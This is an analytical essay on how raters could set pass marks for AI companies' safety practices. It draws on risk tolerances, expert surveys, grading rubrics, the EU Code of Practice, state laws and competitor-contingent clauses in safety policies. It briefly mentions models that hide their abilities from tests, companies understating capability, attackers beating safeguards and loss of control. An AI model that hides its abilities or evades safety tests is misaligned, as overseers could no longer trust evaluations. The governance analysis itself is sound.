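Nuclear engineers could estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of individual parts, without observing hundreds of meltdowns. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 1,000 uses, and nothing makes them fail together, both will fail about once in a million uses. This calculation is harder for AI safeguards. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, found that skilled attackers given ten tries got past safeguards about half the time. An attacker who has beaten one safeguard may also be able to beat the next with the same trick, so a company can't simply multiply the failure rates.

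A rater who borrows a standard also has to choose an industry to borrow it from. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that regulators' limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from a one-in-a-million chance per year to one in 100 billion. A company's risk could therefore be 100,000 times the strictest limit and still meet the most lenient one. Industries also differ in their methods, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that no single approach fits them all.

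### What experts agree on

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what the leading AI companies should do. The 51 who replied used a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the average across all the statements was 1.39. For the typical statement, 85% of respondents agreed and fewer than 5% disagreed. Ninety-eight percent wanted companies to assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and hire outsiders to audit it.

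The survey is good evidence of which precautions these experts want. It is much weaker evidence of how strong they think the precautions should be, because many of the statements depend on words that people can interpret differently:

| What companies should do | Average agreement | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Place "appropriate" restrictions on powerful models after release | 1.8 | Who may use a model, and for what |
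| Have "a significant fraction" of employees work on safety | 1.7 | Whether 5% is enough, or 50% |
| Take "adequate" measures against espionage | 1.6 | Which spies the company must be able to keep out |
| Pause development if a model has "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities | 1.6 | How dangerous is too dangerous |
| Increase outside scrutiny in proportion to capability | 1.6 | How much scrutiny any given model needs |

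Agreement was lower for some of the more specific statements. It averaged 1.6 for "adequate" measures against espionage and 1.4 for security that would eventually match an intelligence agency's. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement. They consider the abstract wording a strength, since others can work out the details of practices that already have broad support, but a grader needs those details to set a pass mark.

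Even if experts agreed on the details, they might not think the whole list was enough. The respondents suggested another 50 practices they thought were missing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts as a step towards agreeing on what would be sufficient for AI development to continue. It predicts that the survey would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

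Later surveys haven't settled the matter. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which surveyed 76 experts, again found some agreement on transparency, outside scrutiny and assessing risks in advance. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The researchers asked about the size of 24 risks, but not how strong each precaution should be.

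The answers still show that the experts think the industry is far from safe. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical mitigations in place, it was still above 5% for all 24.

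A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year, which is ten thousand times the regulators' most lenient limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people. The comparison is rough, because those limits usually apply to one kind of activity or site, and some of the catastrophes in the survey would be purely financial. But the experts evidently don't expect practical precautions to bring AI's risk anywhere near the level other industries accept.

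### A stated risk tolerance

A risk tolerance can determine how strong a precaution needs to be. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

Suppose a regulator decides that a company's model may contribute to an average of one attack every 1,000 years that kills at least 1,000 people. Experts estimate that 20 groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack. Without safeguards, 1 in 500 of them would succeed because of the model's help. That makes 0.04 attacks a year, or 40 times the regulator's limit, so the safeguards have to stop at least 97.5% of attempts (39 out of every 40). A rater can test whether the company meets that pass mark.

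| Estimated danger without safeguards | Attacks a year | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower than in the example | 0.004 | 75% |
| As in the example | 0.04 | 97.5% |
| Twice as high | 0.08 | 98.75% |
| Ten times higher | 0.4 | 99.75% |

Campos and colleagues set thresholds in pairs for this reason. Once a company has fixed its risk tolerance and measured what a model can do, it can use its risk model to work out how strong its safeguards must be, at a minimum. In their hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, needs a particular level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

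The estimate of danger is the weak point, because nobody knows how many groups would attempt an attack or how much a model would help them. A tenfold error in either direction moves the pass mark from 97.5% to 75% or 99.75%. Koessler and colleagues think such estimates are still too unreliable to decide whether a company may release a model. They recommend using a risk tolerance to help set capability thresholds, which are abilities, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, that trigger extra safeguards. Companies would then base most decisions on those thresholds, because testers can measure what a model can do more reliably than how much harm it will cause.

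A tolerance also has to specify what it covers. American regulators used to limit the risk from each of three hazards of a rocket launch to 30 in a million. They later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the three. If AI companies each chose their own tolerance, their risks would also add up. If nine companies each accepted a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one company causing a catastrophe would be almost 9% a year.

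Some regulators use two limits. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A safety rater could likewise fail companies above the upper limit, pass those below the lower one, and grade the rest on whether they have taken every practicable precaution.

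Few AI companies have stated a tolerance in anything like this form, partly because risk is hard to estimate. Stelling and colleagues discuss a framework that describes the science of assessing AI risk as still developing. They accept this, but reply that a company will be operating with some tolerance anyway, so it should state what that tolerance currently is.

Another reason may be fear of lawsuits. At a workshop held alongside the 2023 survey, participants listed liability among the obstacles to better practice, because a plaintiff could use a company's disclosures about risk as evidence against it. A company that publishes the number of deaths it considers tolerable could also expect bad press. Yet the experts in the survey, about half of whom worked at AI companies, agreed that companies should publish the level of risk they are willing to take (1.4 on average).

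Choosing the number also requires value judgments, such as how to weigh possible deaths against possible cures and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces this problem to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis and argued that it had to consider public values. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy to make these judgments than companies, which profit from the activity while other people bear much of the risk.

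### A rubric for safety frameworks

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a way for experts to grade frameworks without first agreeing on a number. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization that also produced the 2023 survey. Their rubric has seven criteria, which they break down into 21 indicators:

| Question | Criteria | Examples of indicators |
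|---|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness | Evidence that the safeguards work; safety margins |
| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment | Enough money and staff; protection from interference by product teams |
| Can outsiders check? | Transparency, external scrutiny | Clear commitments; audits by third parties |

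Graders give the framework one of six grades on each criterion, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The grade depends on how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement and whether the effort matches the stakes. The line between adequate and inadequate therefore falls between B, where the effort "appears commensurate with the stakes", and C, where it is "just short of commensurate".

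This is an absolute standard. Alaga and colleagues allow that the ideal framework might forbid a company to train its most advanced models until it can formally verify that they are safe, in which case following every current best practice would not be enough. But two graders who disagree about the stakes can read the same framework and disagree about whether it is adequate. The rubric gives them no sample commitments for guidance, and Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that graders may struggle to tell the middle grades apart.

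They suggest applying the rubric in three ways:

- In a survey, independent experts (ideally more than 20) grade each criterion, and the organizers publish the averages. This is the cheapest method.
- In a Delphi study, the experts also see each other's grades and reasons, discuss them in a workshop and can then change their minds. They may learn from each other, but they may also defer to the most prominent person in the room.
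- In an audit, graders get access to confidential documents and staff. They can learn much more about whether a company follows its framework, but only if the company cooperates.

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade. They argue that a framework with As for five criteria and Fs for credibility and robustness wouldn't deserve praise, but it would average 2.86, a B-, on the American grade-point scale. They suggest multiplying the scores for the three questions instead of averaging them, so a framework that wouldn't work gets little credit for transparency.

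### How examiners set a pass mark

Professional examiners often have to set a pass mark on which experts disagree. One common solution is the Angoff method, which the psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. Each judge imagines a candidate who is just good enough to pass and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of these estimates is the score that judge would require.

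| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Score required | 2.60 | 2.00 | 2.60 | 2.40 |

The pass mark is 2.4 out of 4, or 60%. If the examiners replace the first question with one as hard as the fourth, the pass mark falls to 1.9, or about 48%. This adjustment partly answers Glass's complaint that a fixed pass mark is harsh or lenient depending on the questions. The judges' idea of a barely competent candidate can still be arbitrary, but they have to apply it to every question, and others can see where the judges disagree.

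In many versions of the method, the judges then discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates did and revise, which makes the standard partly comparative. Judges who learn that hardly anyone answered a question correctly tend to lower their estimates, which makes sense if they had misjudged its difficulty. Similar information about AI companies could mislead them. If no company has taken a precaution, it may be because all of them are neglecting it, and the judges shouldn't lower the standard in response.

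To use the method on AI companies, a rater would need a list of precautions with a described scale for each, such as SaferAI's steps from 0% to 100%. For each precaution, the judges would then choose the lowest step a barely adequate company could be on. The judges might each imagine a different company, because nobody has seen a barely adequate AI company, whereas medical examiners have usually met many barely competent students.

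Stating a tolerable level of risk would give judges a narrower question to answer, such as how strong a company's security must be to keep the yearly risk of a catastrophic theft below 1 in 10,000. They would still disagree about the answer, but a judge who thought 1 in 10,000 was too lenient could no longer act on that view by demanding stronger security. The argument over values would take place in public before the panel met.

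The rater would also have to set a minimum score for each essential precaution, so that companies couldn't offset a dangerous gap with high scores elsewhere. Suppose the judges require 90% for security, 75% for testing and 50% for whistleblower protection, and the pass mark is the average of these, about 72%. A company that scored 25% for security and 100% for the other two would average 75% and pass, even though thieves could probably steal its models.

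The choice of judges would matter too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. A panel of machine-learning researchers might therefore set a lower bar than one of safety specialists, some of whom probably entered the field because they were already worried. Schuett and colleagues suggest that future surveys include people from aviation, nuclear power and safety engineering, and it would make sense for a grading panel to include them too.

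The rater should publish how much the judges disagree. In the exam above, the three judges would set pass marks of 65%, 50% and 65%, so the average is 60%, with a standard error of 5 points. A candidate who scores 62% passes, but three different judges might well have set a pass mark above that. Twenty judges who disagreed just as much would reduce the standard error to about 2 points.

### Raising the bar as models improve

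In the example with the 20 groups, a model twice as helpful to attackers needed safeguards that let through half as many attempts to stay within the same tolerance. A standard can therefore be fixed even if it requires stronger precautions as capability rises, because the amount of acceptable risk stays the same.

Companies already act on this principle to some extent. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

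A rising standard makes grades harder to compare over time. Suppose a company scores 50% one year, when its models require 55%, and 60% the next, when they require 80%. Its practices have improved by 10 points, but its shortfall has grown from 5 points to 20. Its grade would rise if based only on practices but fall if based only on the shortfall, so a rater should publish both numbers.

Tightening the standard without warning would also be unfair, so a rater could publish in advance the precautions required at each level of capability. Companies with weaker models would face a less strict standard, which is reasonable if their models are less dangerous. But a company could then gain by making its model look less capable than it is, so outsiders would have to run the capability tests or check them.

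More capable models may bring greater benefits as well as greater risks, and Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify tolerating more risk. A society might knowingly accept more risk from a model that cures diseases. If so, it should raise its risk tolerance openly, because a rater who quietly relaxed the required precautions would hide the decision from the people it affects.

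Safety standards can also weaken without anyone deciding to lower them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review led from Oxford, points out that many companies now assess marginal risk, the danger a model adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a rival's. Suppose a rule allows each new model to be up to 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the latest model is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original, and no company has broken the rule.

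Ziosi and colleagues compare this gradual rise in risk to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. A marginal-risk test that uses a rival's model as its baseline is a relative standard, even if it contains precise numbers, because what one company may do depends on what another has done. A rater who wants an absolute standard needs a fixed baseline, such as the level of risk before a certain date.

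### What remains unsettled

Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems into those on which scientists lack consensus, those where AI doesn't fit established risk management, and those where companies fail to apply what is already agreed. They count the inconsistent use of risk criteria across companies as one such failure, so a rater can reasonably expect companies to fix it now. But they find no consensus on how to build a comprehensive model of AI risks. A company that can't produce one may be trying as hard as anyone could, even though this makes the public no safer.

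Experts also question whether AI companies should rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Graders could judge that argument instead of checking for specific precautions, which would let a company meet the standard in its own way. But a safety case can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that it may create a false sense of safety.

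There is also no agreed way to combine different risks into one verdict. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* leaves open whether a single unacceptable risk should make a model unacceptable overall. Some traditional methods let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another. That may work for two hazards that could kill similar numbers of people, but it is hard to see how better privacy could make up for a greater risk of biological attack.

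Failing a company for any unacceptable risk avoids such trades, but makes graders' mistakes matter more. Suppose graders wrongly fail an adequate company 10% of the time in each of six domains, independently. If one failure is enough to fail overall, 47% of adequate companies will fail. Graders could apply the rule only to risks that might kill many people. With two such domains, the same error rate would fail 19% of adequate companies.

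## What laws and company policies treat as enough

If experts can't agree on what is adequate, a rater could take the pass mark from the law. The European Union and three American states now have rules for the companies that build the most capable models. Several of those companies also have their own policies on when a model is too dangerous to release.

### Acceptable risk under the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", roughly meaning risks of large-scale harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act doesn't make clear what this involves in practice. The Code of Practice of July 2025 fills in the details. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof that they do.

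Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how a company decides whether to go ahead with a model:

1. The company lists the risks its model could pose. Four are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. For each of these, it defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current abilities.
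3. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. It tests the model and applies the tiers with a safety margin, in case the tests missed something or users get around the safeguards.
5. It goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and hold back or withdraw the model if necessary.

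The Code does not state how much risk is acceptable. The company decides that when it writes its tiers, and it can express its risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit research group, shows how much this leaves open. In one version, a model reaches a cyberattack tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. If one company used that threshold and another used forty hours, a model that could manage twenty-hour challenges would need extra safeguards only at the first company, even though both thresholds are measurable. METR drew the template mainly from the Code but doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

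The EU's AI Office can push back, for example by asking why forty hours is safe. It receives each signatory's full framework and a report on each model, in which the company must justify its verdict and describe what would invalidate it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, includes a statement in which the experts who led the drafting urge the EU to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people. If the unit stays small, companies' own tiers will probably get less scrutiny.

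Raters outside the Office see much less, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Parts of the Code set fixed requirements. The 2023 expert survey referred only to "adequate" measures against espionage, but under the Code companies must design their security to stop at least a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. A company must also report a death linked to its model within ten days of learning of the link.

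A rater could therefore use the Code to fail a company that has no measurable tiers or that skips a required outside test. Passing a company is harder to justify, because a company could follow every step and still set its tiers too high.

### What "state of the art" requires

The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that companies accept as best at a given time. "State of the art" is a higher standard, meaning the forefront of research, governance and technology. A signatory's framework, tests, and methods for modelling and estimating risk must all be state of the art. Its safeguards must be "appropriate", meaning suitable and necessary to keep the risk acceptable.

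Best practice in this sense is a relative standard, so it could fall if every company relaxed its practices at once. The state of the art is less likely to fall, because a published testing method remains available after companies stop using it. The state of the art resembles SaferAI's peer ceiling but also includes methods no company has adopted.

But even state-of-the-art tests can miss a danger if no test can reliably catch a model that hides its abilities. The company chooses the size of the safety margin meant to cover such cases. A rater could use "state of the art" as a pass mark for how well a company tests its models, but would need something else to judge whether the models are safe enough.

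### Comparing one model with another

A signatory can skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It doesn't need independent outside testers before release, for example, or a published summary of its report. The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
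- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model can qualify if it has gone through the full assessment and its risks were judged acceptable. A model that was already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can qualify without an assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

This relative standard is fairly limited in scope. A company can't use it for a new model that is clearly more capable than every reference model, so it offers little help with frontier models. The company also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which it will usually have only for its own models and those it can download. Since any newer reference model must first pass a full assessment, the provision limits the gradual rise in risk that Ziosi and colleagues warn about.

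The Code's security rules contain a looser comparison. They don't require a company to protect a model from theft if a more capable one is publicly available for download. This is reasonable because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But it lets one company end another's obligation by publicly releasing a more capable model, whether or not that release was safe.

A rater who wants an absolute standard should leave out both provisions and instead ask what risk the model poses and what the company has done about it.

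### Three state laws about keeping promises

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes it. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it incorporates international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Neither provision specifies where a threshold should be.

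New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

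These are duties to publish, report, follow and check, and none sets a maximum for the risk a model may pose. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it's legally unclear what counts as a violation.

A law that requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks can be harder on a company that promises more. Suppose one company commits to outside testing before every release, then skips it once. Another commits only to consider outside testing, and never does any. Only the first has broken its framework, although it has taken more precautions.

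The wording of a framework therefore matters a great deal. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain situations. In its August revision, Stelling and colleagues found only that it "may notify" them. A regulator could prove that a company broke the first promise, but the second is almost impossible to break. (The revision came before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't simply be blamed for it.)

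A rater also has to check which document the law covers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company addresses the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so breaking a promise in the better-known policy does not necessarily violate the law.

Requiring only a published framework would be far too lenient a test of adequacy, because every company that SaferAI rated had published one, including those with the lowest scores. The test would still separate some companies. Of the nine in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute urges the other four to do so.

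The three laws are more useful for judging whether companies do what they say, which SaferAI's scores don't measure. A rater could fail a company in New York or California for breaking its published framework. Illinois's audits may eventually provide better evidence, if auditors look at what companies actually do and outsiders can read the results. In all three states, the rater would still have to judge separately whether the framework is any good.

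### Safeguards that depend on competitors

The policies of four leading companies have included competitor-contingent clauses, which let a company relax or reconsider a safeguard because of what its rivals do. A pass mark taken from such a policy may therefore reflect rivals' behavior as well as what the company itself thinks the danger requires.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

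Google DeepMind added a clause to its safety policy in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues report that the clause lets the company justify releasing a model partly by how little risk the model adds compared with competitors' models.

Meta's 2025 framework, which METR quotes, sets thresholds according to whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios on Meta's list. If a model would do so and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta will stop development. These thresholds are comparative, because a model that only matches what attackers can already get elsewhere might not meet them.

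Anthropic has changed its approach the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A later version let it lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, provided that it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Version 3, in February 2026, replaced the unilateral pause with commitments that apply in particular competitive situations. The July 2026 revision, version 3.4, has three of them:

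| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can |
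| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" is a demanding condition. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have such a model. If both rivals can show that the risk is contained, Anthropic has to match them. If even one of them can't, neither of the first two commitments applies, so Anthropic has no firm commitment to delay and promises only that it "would strongly consider" pausing.

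If Anthropic bases a decision heavily on the argument that its models add little to the existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the decision. Anthropic must then also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, and acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

### Why companies want these clauses

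Anthropic argues that the public's safety depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Others in the industry share the concern. An Anthropic executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned that fixed thresholds could put companies at a disadvantage if their competitors use weaker safeguards.

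The strength of this argument depends on the kind of risk. In the earlier example of 20 groups a year that seek help with an attack, an unguarded model led to 0.04 attacks a year. If a rival offers an equally helpful model with no safeguards, all 20 groups can use it, and there will be about 0.04 attacks a year whatever the first company does, so its safeguards achieve very little. But if the rival's model is only half as helpful, it leads to 0.02 attacks a year, and the first company would double that by removing its own safeguards.

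Losing control of a model is different because each company adds its own risk, so a rival's carelessness is no excuse. Suppose a careless company has a 1% chance each year of losing control of its model, and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. Together they have about a 1.1% chance of at least one accident a year. If the careful company drops to its rival's standard, that rises to about 2%.

If applied honestly, OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase would allow the change in the first case and forbid it in the second. But OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met, when it has a commercial reason to go ahead.

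It's harder to test the claim that a careful company must stay at the frontier to do useful safety research. A company with weaker models might be unable to study the most dangerous behaviour, or might be able to study it nearly as well with somewhat older systems. And if every company believes it is the careful one, they all have a reason to keep building frontier models.

### The warning that standards could fall together

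Stelling and colleagues warn that clauses like these make companies' standards depend on each other. When one company lowers its safeguards, it also lowers the baseline the others measure themselves against, even if no company intends this.

If three companies have safeguards that stop 97%, 95% and 80% of attacks, and the first two can relax theirs as long as they stay slightly ahead of the weakest, both could drop to 81%. Under a clause like OpenAI's they couldn't go any lower, but the least careful company would have set the standard for all three. Under a test like Meta's, two companies about to release equally dangerous models could each conclude that its own model wasn't unique because of the other's.

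The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had cited competitors' behaviour. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* said the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

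This doesn't prove that the clauses caused the retreat. The companies face the same competitive pressure whether or not they write it into their policies, and a company without such a clause could rewrite its policy when a pledge became hard to keep. Outsiders can at least learn from a published clause, in advance, when a safeguard might weaken. The clause also makes a retreat easier to defend, since the company can say that it kept to its policy.

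Companies can also push each other to improve. Anthropic's third commitment requires it to try to match a competitor's better safeguard, and the EU's "state of the art" standard rises whenever someone develops a better method. The effect of a relative standard depends largely on whether a company must match its best peers or only do better than the worst.

Anthropic thinks the best solution would be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, and Stelling and colleagues also think companies may need some way to coordinate. The two sides disagree about how much a company should promise in the meantime. The companies' recent calls for a pause don't resolve this disagreement. According to the Future of Life Institute, each pause would take effect only if several companies, including some in the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. None of the proposals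 specifies what would trigger the pause or end it.

### What a ranking would miss

The four companies that weakened their pause pledges hold the top four places in the July 2026 Index, and none has dropped in rank since December 2025. The ranking does not show that they weakened these pledges, and a reader who saw nothing else might conclude from Meta's rise that its commitments had become stronger.

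A ranking of safeguards also works badly with a clause like OpenAI's, under which the company can lower its safeguards only if it stays more protective than the rival that prompted the change. OpenAI could give up most of its lead over that rival and still rank above it.

An absolute standard would reflect the loss of the safeguard if the rater gave the safeguard enough weight. The overall scores in the Index barely reflected it. The top three companies each lost less than a tenth of a point between December and July, and Meta's score rose. Changes in other domains can easily hide the effect of a weaker pledge on an overall score.

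Raters could score unconditional commitments separately from those that depend on competitors. Anthropic's policy already makes this possible. One column of its table lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another lists what it thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. For models that could automate AI research, the industry column lists security at roughly the second-highest of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. In its own column, the company promises ambitious security research projects but doesn't commit to that level.

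A rater could use the industry column as a provisional pass mark and grade Anthropic on the gap between the two columns. Anthropic could hardly call the standard unreasonable, since it wrote it. Other companies might object to a pass mark written by a competitor, so the rater would need to check it with outside experts before applying it to them.

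## How rated organisations respond

Raters hope that a poor grade will push a company to become safer. The Future of Life Institute says it publishes the AI Safety Index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", since competition may otherwise reward companies for putting profit before safety. AI companies' record of responding to such pressure is much shorter than that of polluters, governments, carmakers and internet companies.

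### Polluters rated for investors

KLD Research & Analytics was one of the first firms to rate companies for investors who wanted to own only responsible ones. Its analysts recorded which items on a list of environmental "strengths" and "concerns" applied to each company. Most items were absolute, such as penalties for mishandling hazardous waste. At least one was relative, because KLD recorded a concern if a company's toxic emissions were among the highest of the companies it followed.

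Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, examined several hundred American firms. They expected a poor rating to have the most effect on firms that could improve cheaply or had the most to gain from improving. The rating agency KLD had recently begun rating many more firms, so they could compare newly rated firms with others. Firms with poor ratings then improved their environmental performance more than the rest did. Most of the difference came from firms in highly regulated industries and firms that still had cheap improvements available.

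This was probably a real change. The usual measure in this research is pounds of toxic chemicals released, which American plants have to report to the government, and a firm can't lower that figure by publishing a better policy. (It could misreport the figure, but that would be illegal.)

Firms may also respond to their rivals' ratings. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) tracked the toxic emissions of companies that KLD started rating between 2001 and 2004, and of companies that stayed unrated. According to Chicago Booth, the sample included chemical manufacturers, mines, electrical utilities and waste-management firms. Both groups changed their behaviour as KLD rated more of their peers, but the unrated companies did so only in highly regulated industries. Managers at the unrated companies may have expected to be rated next.

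Favourable ratings, however, can lead firms to do less. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study by Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos of some of KLD's earliest ratings, from the early 1990s, in which favourably rated firms later gave less to charity. BYU Marriott reports that they think managers cut donations for fear that shareholders would disapprove. A good grade helps a company only if the people it depends on value what the grade measures. An AI company whose investors thought that caution meant slowness might not want to rank first on safety.

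KLD's criticism was also more accurate than its praise. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that the concerns it listed summarized firms' past environmental record fairly well, and that firms with more concerns polluted slightly more in later years. The strengths it listed didn't accurately predict pollution or violations. If AI ratings work the same way, readers can learn more from the precautions a company lacks than from its impressive policies.

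### The World Bank's ranking of countries

In 2006 the World Bank began ranking nearly every country by how easy its regulations made it to do business. The ranking was relative, but the Bank later added a score, known for years as the "distance to frontier", which showed where a country stood between the worst and best performance on each measure. If the worst performance were 101 days to register a company and the best were 1 day, a country that took 31 days would score 70 out of 100. Cutting the wait to 21 days would raise its score to 80, whatever other countries did.

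Like SaferAI's peer ceiling, this score's top mark was the best practice anyone had achieved. The Bank kept the end points fixed for several years at a time, so the score was almost a fixed standard between updates.

Governments mostly talked about their rank in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. Bank staff noticed the appeal of ranking early on, writing in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, collected 51 news stories from 2016 that cited senior officials from 26 countries on the index. Officials from half of those countries had publicly committed to reaching a particular rank. Russia, for example, aimed to rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018.

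More than 50 governments set up committees that used the World Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places in the Bank's ranking. Countries without a committee made 1.2 reforms a year and fell 13 places, so a country could keep reforming and still fall. The committees also seem to have chosen reforms with the ranking in mind, because each reform gained their countries about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 for countries without one.

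The committees may not have caused all of this, since a government keen on reform would probably have set one up anyway. But Doshi and colleagues found that the two groups of countries were similar in income, growth and initial rank.

They also tested whether reform sped up once the ranking appeared, using four measures of how hard it was to start a business in up to 134 countries. The Bank had been publishing most of these figures since 2002, so the test roughly measures what a relative grade adds to absolute information that is already public. They found that it added little. In the first year, the cost of starting a business was about 5% below its existing trend and the number of procedures about 2% below, but neither result is significant at the 5% level. There was no clear effect on waiting times or on the capital a new business needed.

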